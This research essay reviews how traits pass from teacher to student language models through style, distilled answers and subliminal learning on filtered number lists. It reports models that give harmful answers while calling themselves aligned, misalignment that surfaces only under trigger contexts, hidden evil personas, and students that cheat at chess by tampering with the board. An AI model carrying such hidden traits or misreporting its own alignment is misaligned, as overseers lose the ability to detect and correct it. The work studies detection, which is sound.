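One model can write so much like another that its texts are mistaken for the other's. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried to identify who wrote each text, and it attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. It recognised early Kimi models far better, which suggests that Kimi's style has moved towards Claude's. US agencies have reported that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, trained K3 on data from a Claude model, so the style probably did spread from Claude. The similar style doesn't show whether K3 also refuses the requests that Claude refuses.

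Some traits are partly ways of talking, though. Roe and colleagues studied seven traits, including "bliss", which they define as a mystical, effusive tone, so a student that copies the tone has the trait by their definition. Kindness is harder to classify, because a successor that tells every user "I can hear how hard this is" may have inherited only the phrase. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes that a value-like disposition should influence planning and action across changes in surface form, and should persist when there is no immediate approval to gain. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper about how people recognise Claude's character, adds that attributing a pattern to character only renames the pattern unless the attribution predicts behaviour in new cases.

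A developer could show the successor two letters written by people and ask which one a bank should send to a widow who has missed a payment. If the successor reliably picks the gentler letter, its kindness goes beyond phrasing, but if it picks at random, it has inherited only a kind way of writing.

### Describing itself alike

Asking a model about its values is much easier than testing them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked how well models' answers predict their behaviour. They asked 12 models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pushback, and compared the predictions with measured rates on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing each model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models'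 answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

A student and its teacher may therefore describe themselves the same way because nearly every assistant does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, from three different companies, gave nearly identical descriptions of themselves. The profiles of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also had a correlation of 0.73, but this may not be a sign of inheritance, because across the nine models that people rated, self-descriptions were unrelated or inversely related to the ratings on every factor except verbosity, which is a feature of style. Even a student that calls itself Claude may have learned little more than the name, since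 *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misstated their maker mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

It is also easy to change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to revise their answer to a moral dilemma to match the user's opinion hardly changed.

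A model can behave harmfully and still identify itself as aligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow flawed task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six such tasks, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, risky financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although at least one of their ten answers was harmful on 65 to 97 percent of the test questions. When the model trained on insecure code had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly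 97 percent of the time if its answer was harmless, but only 14 percent if it was very harmful.

Self-description is some evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how harmful such models were and how they assessed themselves. Some models always chose the aligned description in Weckauff and colleagues' test, but when the researchers asked in other ways, even these models rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself. How reliable the answers are seems to depend on the flawed task and on how the question is asked.

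A student of the insecure-code model would match its teacher's whole persona if it gave harmful answers while calling itself aligned, because it would share the teacher's mismatch between behavior and self-description. If it only called itself aligned, it would match the teacher's self-description, but so would almost any other assistant.

### Choosing alike

Tests of a model's choices come closest to measuring what people mean by values. In *Imprinting* (2026), students' choices about avoiding harm shifted towards their teacher's after ordinary task training. But a match in choices can be uninformative, because models have a lot in common. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour from the average behaviour of the others and got a correlation of 0.53. They estimated that only about 10 percent of the reliably measurable variation in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws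 in how a task is scored, was specific to the model, compared with about 97 percent on tests of whether agents violate the policies they work under. It is therefore much better evidence of inheritance if the successor and the first model break the same policies in the same situations than if they exploit the same scoring flaws.

A match between student and teacher in a single setting is not enough to show inheritance. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured 11 traits, including fear and surprise, in nine models across five deployment contexts. Differences between models accounted for 40 percent of the variation in average scores, and differences between contexts for another 40 percent. The remaining 20 percent came from models reacting differently to the same change of context, so a model could rank high on a trait in one context and low in another. A student might therefore match its teacher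 in casual chat but differ from it in a work setting.

The number of behaviours tested matters as well. Many studies of emergent misalignment reduce a model to one number, the share of its answers to a few open questions that a judge, usually another model, considers misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared that number with separate measurements of eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 models in all. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

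Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a shift of 0.5 because it is half of the largest rise possible. Domingues and colleagues then compared the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had exactly the same single score on the eight questions most often used. The average shift across the eight behaviours was also close within these pairs, with a median difference of 0.041. But the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured the same model twice on different samples of questions. In 68 percent of pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the behaviour that differed most in those pairs was usually deception.

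The single score tracks the overall amount of misalignment, with a correlation of 0.84 to the average shift, but it doesn't show what kind of misalignment a model has. Two datasets averaged a score of zero on the eight questions, although one had increased discrimination by 0.18 and the other had increased deception by 0.31. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so chance in training may explain some of the differences between profiles, but two models with equal scores would still behave differently.

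If the successor gets the same score as the first model, that is weak evidence of inheritance. A first model that flatters and a successor that lies could both score 10 percent. To show that the successor inherited the flattery, the developer has to measure flattery in both models.

### Similar inside

An activation probe measures a trait from a model's internal states instead of its output, so it might reveal an inherited trait that the student's answers don't show. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* provides the clearest example.

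The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, and each copy started its own ten-generation lineage. In each lineage, this first teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, a filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those answers. That student then generated numbers to train the next student, and so on. Only the first model in each lineage trained on text about owls, so whatever the later models acquired reached them through subliminal learning.

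To build the probe, the researchers recorded how far fine-tuning had moved each teacher's activations from the original model's. They combined the movements of the other two lineages' teachers into a direction *v* of length one, and scored a student on prompt *q* by

*v* · [*h*(student, *q*) − *h*(original, *q*)],

where *h* stands for the activations at the end of the prompt. The score shows how far the student has moved in the direction that learning to love owls moved the teachers. Using only the other lineages' teachers prevents a student from scoring well merely because it shares some accident of its own teacher's training.

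When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in 100 percent of their answers, the first students in 55.6 percent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The probe score fell more slowly. At the layer the researchers used most, the tenth generation's score was still about 58 percent of the teachers' score.

They then removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, which had been present throughout training. The tenth-generation students no longer mentioned owls in any of their 180 answers, but their probe score stayed positive on all 20 test prompts, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' score. Students in a control lineage whose first model had no owl training scored about zero.

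That control is important because activations can be similar for reasons other than inheritance. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models fine-tuned for different traits and found that all of them had moved in a partly shared direction, which accounted for about half the length of each movement. Some of the resemblance between any two fine-tuned models may therefore show only that both were fine-tuned. The lineage researchers also found that a decoy direction, built only from prompts about dolphins, gave positive readings about as large as those from a direction contrasting owls with dolphins.

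They had better evidence from steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. They measured the movement of each tenth-generation student with the system prompt in place, then added it to the original model with no system prompt. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers, and directions from the control lineages never had that effect. The added direction was nearly as large as the activations, so the experiment shows that the students' movement can make a model mention owls, but not how close the students were to doing so unaided.

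### Traits that do not show

The silent students did inherit the preference for owls, in a form that depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) uses the example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck. A glass that is never struck is still fragile, because fragility concerns what would happen under certain conditions. Likewise, a student can have a trait that it isn't showing if some condition would bring it out, and for the owl students that condition is the usual system prompt.

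The dependence on context is more worrying when the trait is harmful. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent on standard tests but reached 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer inside a code template. These models seem to have a harmful trait even though standard tests rarely or never reveal it.

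At the other extreme, a trait may appear only when someone manipulates the model's activations. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) examined 53 traits in two open models and found that some were absent from normal behaviour but appeared when the researchers steered the model by amplifying an internal direction. Counting every such trait as inherited would include traits that were already latent in the original model. A stricter rule is to call an unexpressed trait inherited only if some realistic prompt brings it out more often in the student than in a comparable student of another teacher. Under this rule, finding a trait only through steering is a reason to keep looking for such a prompt.

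Probes can also miss a trait that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models trained to adopt an evil persona when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, both the models' behaviour and the probe readings stayed near normal, which would have wrongly suggested that the models had no such persona.

### When the score measures the style

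Testing a marker requires a separate measure of values, which is hard to get when the measurement depends on reading the student's prose.

In Roe and colleagues' repeated self-training, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A trial counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score. Only 12 of the 270 trials with free-form documents, which covered three of the seven traits, amplified a trait. Otherwise the traits mostly persisted or decayed. In the version with chat answers, "bliss" lasted at least 20 rounds given enough data.

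One of the few exceptions with chat answers involved "lucky", the trait of superstitious optimism. A model that started from 24 examples of the trait and trained on 40 new answers in each round reached nearly the maximum score by the end. By then, its answers were mostly strings of emojis associated with luck. The judge may have been right that these looked lucky, but they contain no advice or risky decisions, so they are very little evidence of how the model would choose. The result was also fragile, since adding two starting examples made the score fall instead of rise, and none of ten reruns from the same starting model with different random seeds reproduced it.

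If someone had used this run to test whether emojis predict superstition, the answer would have been yes, because the same emojis raised both numbers. Less extreme cases can be put in a simple model. Suppose that the judge's score is

*J* = *T* + *bS*,

where *T* is the student's real trait, *S* is how strongly it writes in the teacher's style, and *b* is how much that style sways the judge. If *T* and *S* vary equally and have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between the score and the style is

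*b* ÷ √(1 + *b*²).

With *b* at 0.5, the correlation is about 0.45. A researcher would report a respectable link between style and values where none exists.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make a model look more changed than it is. When the traits Roe and colleagues studied faded, some of the decline may have been a loss of their typical vocabulary. The coherence scores and emoji counts caught the worst failures, but they wouldn't catch a fluent answer that only sounded less superstitious. Continued preference training, the one setting where traits reliably grew, is harder to interpret because coherence often stayed high while sentences became much shorter.

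Judges' scores vary a great deal even without such a bias. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a model only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A small rise in a student's score therefore needn't mean that it inherited anything harmful.

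*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favour student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. If the first model in the running example graded its successor, it might give higher scores to the successor's answers because they resembled its own, and those scores would be recorded as evidence of good character.

Replacing the judge with a probe may not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on text with no deceptive intent, such as open sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and an actor reciting a liar's lines. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, probably because they were responding partly to how deceptive text tends to sound.

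Word counts can be a fair measure of a trait if someone checks them. The owl experiment counted mentions of owls, which may not reflect a preference for owls, so the researchers had a person and a panel of seven models review 340 answers without seeing how the count had classified them. The person's judgments matched the count on all 340 answers, and the panel's matched on 339. Only 15 of those answers came from the tests without a system prompt, so the check is much weaker for the students that fell silent.

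For broader values such as honesty or kindness, rewording the answers before grading them would help, but perhaps not enough, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the source of most paraphrased answers. It is safer to use a test that doesn't require the successor to write. When the successor chooses between the two letters to the widow, it only has to name one, so a judge can't be swayed by phrases like "quiet resolve" in its writing.

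## Traits carried by data with unrelated content

A reader of the first model's twelve thousand stories can guess what a successor might learn from how the characters behave. Suppose the developer also trains the successor on arithmetic worksheets written by the first model. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the successor could pick up some of the first model's traits from the worksheets, even though they contain no characters, opinions or "quiet resolve".

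### The original experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, turned one copy of a model into a teacher with a particular trait. In some experiments they fine-tuned the copy, and in others they told it in a system prompt that it loved owls. The teacher then produced data in a narrow domain, either number sequences, computer code or written-out reasoning about maths problems. The number version worked like the first step of the ten-generation owl study. The teacher continued lists such as "285, 574, 384", and a student trained on the filtered answers without the owl prompt.

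*Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a news summary, reports that the student models named owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12 percent. Results were similar for other animals and several trees.

Cloud and colleagues compared the students with the original model and with a student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the owl prompt. The second comparison matters because fine-tuning on almost anything can change how a model answers an open question. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even data from a teacher with no preference shifted the probabilities of the tested traits. It also found that a trait could rise sharply and then reverse during training, so a single test at the end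 may miss it.

The more worrying experiments used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. When this teacher generated numbers, the researchers also removed those with bad associations, such as 666. When it reasoned through maths problems, they kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. Students trained on the filtered reasoning still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

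Cloud and colleagues checked whether the trait had spread because the filters missed something. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, and separately put examples of the data into a model's prompt to see whether the model would pick up the trait. Neither method reliably revealed it, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many examples themselves.

The effect also depended on which model learned from the data. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a hidden reference to owls, any capable model should have been able to learn from it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

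### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the transfer of traits depends on a shared model. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Then one small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs are.

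1. The teacher takes one small training step that strengthens the trait. Call the change in its weights *d*.
2. That change also alters outputs unrelated to the trait. Let *h* be one of them, and let *g* be its gradient, which lists how much *h* changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's *h* changes by about *g* · *d*.
3. The student starts from the original weights and takes one step to reduce the squared gap between its own *h* and the teacher's. With step size *η*, its weights change by *η*(*g* · *d*)*g*.
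4. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is *d* · [*η*(*g* · *d*)*g*] = *η*(*g* · *d*)², and a square cannot be negative.

Since *d* was a step towards the trait, a small change that overlaps with *d* also strengthens the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through a fuller version for a network with two separate sets of outputs and find the same squared structure.

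A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows the arithmetic. Its liking for owls is *u* + 2*v*, its liking for the number 384 is 3*u* + *v*, and both weights start at zero. A training step of size 0.1 towards owls changes the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.2). Its owl score rises to 0.5, and its score for 384 happens to rise to 0.5 as well. The student now takes a step of the same size to match the teacher's score for 384:

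0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05)

The student's score for 384 is now 0.5, as intended. Its owl score has also risen, to 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is half the teacher's, although nothing in its training was about owls.

Suppose a student from a different base model, whose liking for 384 is 3*u* − 2*v*, is given the same target. Its step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, −2) = (0.15, −0.10), and its owl score falls by 0.05. The two models connect owls and numbers differently, so the square in step 4 no longer appears and the change can go either way. If the teacher had also been built like this second student, the student's owl score would have risen again, but only by 0.01, because the theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size.

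Real training breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. Teachers and students take many steps, and students usually learn from sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. In the best-known owl experiment, the teacher got its trait from a system prompt, so its weights didn't change, *d* is zero, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the first of these gaps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, could then classify real digits with 55 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of the training steps pointed towards the digit task, but only slightly, with an average cosine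 of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In that network, the theorem's mechanism continued to operate over many training steps and caused nearly all of the transfer.

The theorem assumes that teacher and student share starting weights, but transfer may not require this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by other Pythia models and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students did so, and the animal's probability in those runs typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their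 pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent did, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The original claim that transfer requires a shared base model is therefore too strong, although the effect across models was usually very small.

### Which numbers carry the trait

The theorem doesn't identify which part of the data transmits the trait. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that particular words and numbers become entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. A teacher model that favours owls would then write 087 too often, and a student that learned to write 087 would come to favour owls.

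Schrodi and colleagues later found that students still acquired the preference after entangled numbers were removed. They located the signal in divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. A teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats continue most lists identically, but occasionally one might write 384 where the other would write 391. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that excluding those positions from training eliminated the effect. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) ranked the training tokens by their influence on the student. For most animals, the influential tokens were largely divergence tokens, though the two matched less closely in OLMo models.

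It is also unclear whether the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those rates. The artificial lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In earlier experiments, shuffling a teacher's numbers nearly eliminated the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Number frequencies thus seem to carry much of the trait in some models, while others seem to depend more on the order of the numbers.

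### Learning a direction

Divergence tokens show where the student can learn about the teacher, but not why learning to prefer 384 over 391 should make the student prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers measured the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations, which gave a direction like the ones used for steering. They then measured how training had shifted the student's activations and found that the two directions were closely aligned.

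When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, leaving the system prompt in place, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the student's direction to the untrained model reproduced much of the preference, and undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of it. On this account, a system prompt about owls slightly shifts every output, including the numbers. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to acquire the same internal shift, which then affects what it says about animals.

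This could explain why some traits transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, the more effectively adding a direction to the untrained model steered it towards an animal, the more strongly students acquired that preference (a correlation of 0.75). Steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect, and students acquired none of those preferences. It could also explain why transfer between models is weak, since a direction that means "owl" in one model may not mean the same in another.

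The steering account is probably incomplete. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. Blank and colleagues, however, found close alignment in students of prompted teachers. These conclusions conflict as stated, though the two studies may have compared the students with different vectors. The theorem is easier to reconcile with the steering account, because it describes a change in weights, and such a change can install a direction in the activations.

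### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of these experiments trained the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of adjusting every weight in a matrix *W*, this method leaves *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α* ÷ *r*) *BA*

The rank *r* sets how many independent directions the change can have, and *α* sets its size. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights directly.

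Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. If this were generally true, developers who train all of a model's weights would have little reason to worry about subliminal learning.

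In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced both results to the choice of settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3 percent. With 500,000 lists, every rank and full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly. Going through 10,000 lists 40 times didn't have the same effect, so the number of different examples seems to matter. These figures are close to best cases, because Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave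 the strongest transfer.

The evidence now favours Feng and colleagues on the main question. The apparent limit on transfer was largely due to a shortage of data. Tang and colleagues independently obtained transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, using plain gradient descent. That result also counts against Blank and colleagues' claim that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately.

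Studies also disagree on whether penalising a model for moving away from its starting point reduces transfer. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving far from the starting weights strengthened transfer, perhaps because a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that a penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities, strict early in training and relaxed later, substantially reduced transfer. The results may differ because one penalty acts on weights and the other on word probabilities. Kitkana and Arora tried the second kind in their digit network, and accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 percent.

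### When a related trait arrives

Most studies test the student only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested each student for 30 traits of the same type, such as 30 colours. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z*′, they calculated

*SL*(*z*, *z*′) = average over questions of log [*p*(*z*′ after training) ÷ *p*(*z*′ before training)].

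When a teacher loved emerald, its student's preference for green could increase more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, or about 75 percent, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. In 508 of the 900, a trait from the same group, such as a preference for a similar colour, increased more than the teacher's own.

The 75 percent figure is weaker evidence against inheritance than it sounds, because these students put the teacher's trait first among 30 candidates about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for a student that had learned nothing about its teacher. The measure also favors answers that start from a low probability, since a rise from 1 to 3 percent counts for more than a rise from 20 to 40. Zhao and Zhong found the same general pattern when they ranked answers by their final probabilities,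 so the measure doesn't account for it.

If the result extends to more serious traits, a teacher that flatters users could produce a student that doesn't flatter but agrees too quickly. A test for flattery might miss that student, and if a marker flagged it, validation against flattery alone would count the flag as a false alarm. Zhao and Zhong studied colours, cities, animals and trees, so it is unknown whether values form similar clusters.

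A student's match with its teacher's trait can also be ambiguous. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experimenters have used teachers that like the animal being tested. A student that names owls may therefore have acquired the liking or only a tendency to mention owls. Blank and colleagues note that students of cat-loving teachers never name the cat as their least favourite animal, which favours a real preference. A teacher that hates owls would be a better test.

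### Two meanings of style

If "style" means surface style, it did not carry these traits. A filtered list of numbers has no tone or stock phrases, and the student is never trained on the teacher's prose, so it cannot pick up the teacher's favorite phrases. A marker such as "quiet resolve" would therefore fail to detect the trait every time it passed, and its sensitivity in these cases would be zero.

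Some inherited traits come with their own vocabulary. Nief and colleagues describe students that answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", and Feng and colleagues counted how often animals appeared in students' short stories. Counting words could reveal a preference for cats, but it would be detecting the trait itself in the student's behaviour. Someone would also have to know which word to look for, and a tendency to deceive users has no characteristic word.

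"Style" could instead mean every statistical regularity in the teacher's output, including which number it writes after 574. Style in this sense covers the traits. The owl student and the control student differ only in the lists they trained on, so whatever made the owl student prefer owls must be a regularity in those lists. But this is true almost by definition, and it doesn't help an observer know what to look for.

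Interpreting such regularities takes much more than a word count. In Pythia, a table of number frequencies might show that the owl teacher's lists were unusual, but only when compared with lists from the same model without the trait, and it still wouldn't show that the difference had anything to do with owls. Finding divergence tokens requires running at least two versions of the teacher, one of them with a different trait. There are more direct methods. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from the changes in a student's weights, and describes earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from its data by searching for a suitable prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that data from steered teachers produces gradients that correlate with the steering vector, which could become a way to audit data. These methods are promising, but they need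 access to a model's internals or a lot of computation, and they lack the simplicity and readability that made style attractive as a proxy.

The data alone doesn't determine how much of a trait the student will take from it. The same lists produced a student that usually chose cats or one that hardly ever did, depending on how Feng and colleagues trained it. Every regularity in the data was the same in both cases, so premise 3, which requires the style and the traits to pass in related amounts, also fails under the broad definition.

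Traits can also pass in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the training text. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary documents, removed text that mentioned the target animal, and used the teacher only to supply probabilities for each next word. The students still acquired the teacher's preference for it. When the researchers also excluded animal names from the teacher's probabilities, transfer fell sharply, but some remained if teacher and student came from the same model.

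### Is the laboratory too special?

A sceptic could still doubt that these results matter to a real developer, because a liking for owls is trivial, the experimenters chose conditions that produce the effect, and small changes can make it vanish. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model said "wolf" in 9 percent of answers before training. After training, it said "wolf" in 50 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13 percent without it. The ten-generation owl study also found that the effect depended on context.

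The early work could fairly be criticized for testing simple traits, and the researchers acknowledged this, according to a press release from Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since tested harder cases. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in strings of words and had it answer unrelated everyday requests. They then removed anything about counting or spelling and trained a student on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 percent, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27 percent. Another teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, replied in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's.

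Their last experiment is the closest to a safety problem. They steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model and at most 7 percent for control students. Subliminal learning can therefore transmit behavior that a developer would care about, and behavior that appears only under a particular condition.

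Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is. Some of the results needed favourable settings. In the hardest task, a student learned to predict the outputs of a small random network only when it saw the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words. With ordinary sampled text, it learned only the format of the answers. The French and chess results also relied on those probabilities, but the letter-counting result did not.

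A teacher and student can share a base model in ordinary development. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often get better results from distillation by starting the student from weights derived from the teacher. A company would also meet this condition if it kept its base model and repeated the later stages of training with data from its previous assistant. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method, and large datasets made transfer stronger in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary prose can carry some traits even between unrelated models.

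These students learned almost entirely from one teacher's data, whereas a commercial model learns from many sources, which could weaken the effect a great deal. None of these experiments measured the effect in a full commercial training run, so a figure like 87 percent doesn't predict what would happen in a real product. But the absence of the first model's style can rule out inherited traits only if a style check catches nearly every case, and one realistic route that it can't detect is enough to make it unreliable for that purpose. If the successor starts from the same base model as the first, the developer should test it for flattery even if the only inherited data is arithmetic worksheets. If it starts from a new base model, the worksheets are probably a minor concern.

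## Traits carried by ordinary answers across model families

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, and they mostly pass traits between models that share a base model. Developers are more likely to train a model on another model's written answers, and the two models may come from different companies. Several studies from 2026 suggest that a successor built on a new base model could, for example, learn physics from the first model's correct solutions and also take on some of its attitudes.

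### Two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

*Imprinting*, an October 2026 study, tested this with two teachers made from Qwen3-32B. Both trained on the same 22 unfinished first-person sentences, but with opposite endings. For the sentence beginning "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", the harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to go ahead. During training, the researchers also pushed each teacher's activations towards the opposite ending, so it had to learn to prefer its own ending despite the push.

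They measured the result with ManagerBench, which tests whether a model managing an operation puts its goal or people's safety first. In one scenario, a delivery company's AI can halve delivery times, but with a 5 percent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original Qwen3-32B chose the safer option in 50.6 percent of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3 percent and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9 percent. A control teacher, trained on sentences of the same form about topics such as metres and feet, chose it in 48.6 percent, close to the original model.

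Next, the teachers solved science and engineering questions step by step. The researchers kept the 6,943 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer per teacher for each question. They then fine-tuned three smaller student models on each teacher's answers. Qwen2.5-7B is an older model from the same family as the teachers, while Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B come from other companies. The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

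| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Untouched teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two built teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.0 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

In all three cases, the students rank in the same order as their teachers. The table also shows why a student has to be compared with students of other teachers. Granite became slightly more careful after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, so a developer who compared it only with its own behavior before training would have thought the teacher's influence was good.

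The table reports one training run for each pair of student and teacher. The researchers repeated the runs behind the gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points with two other random seeds and found smaller gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. Even 16.7 points is a large effect for training data made up of correct answers to science questions.

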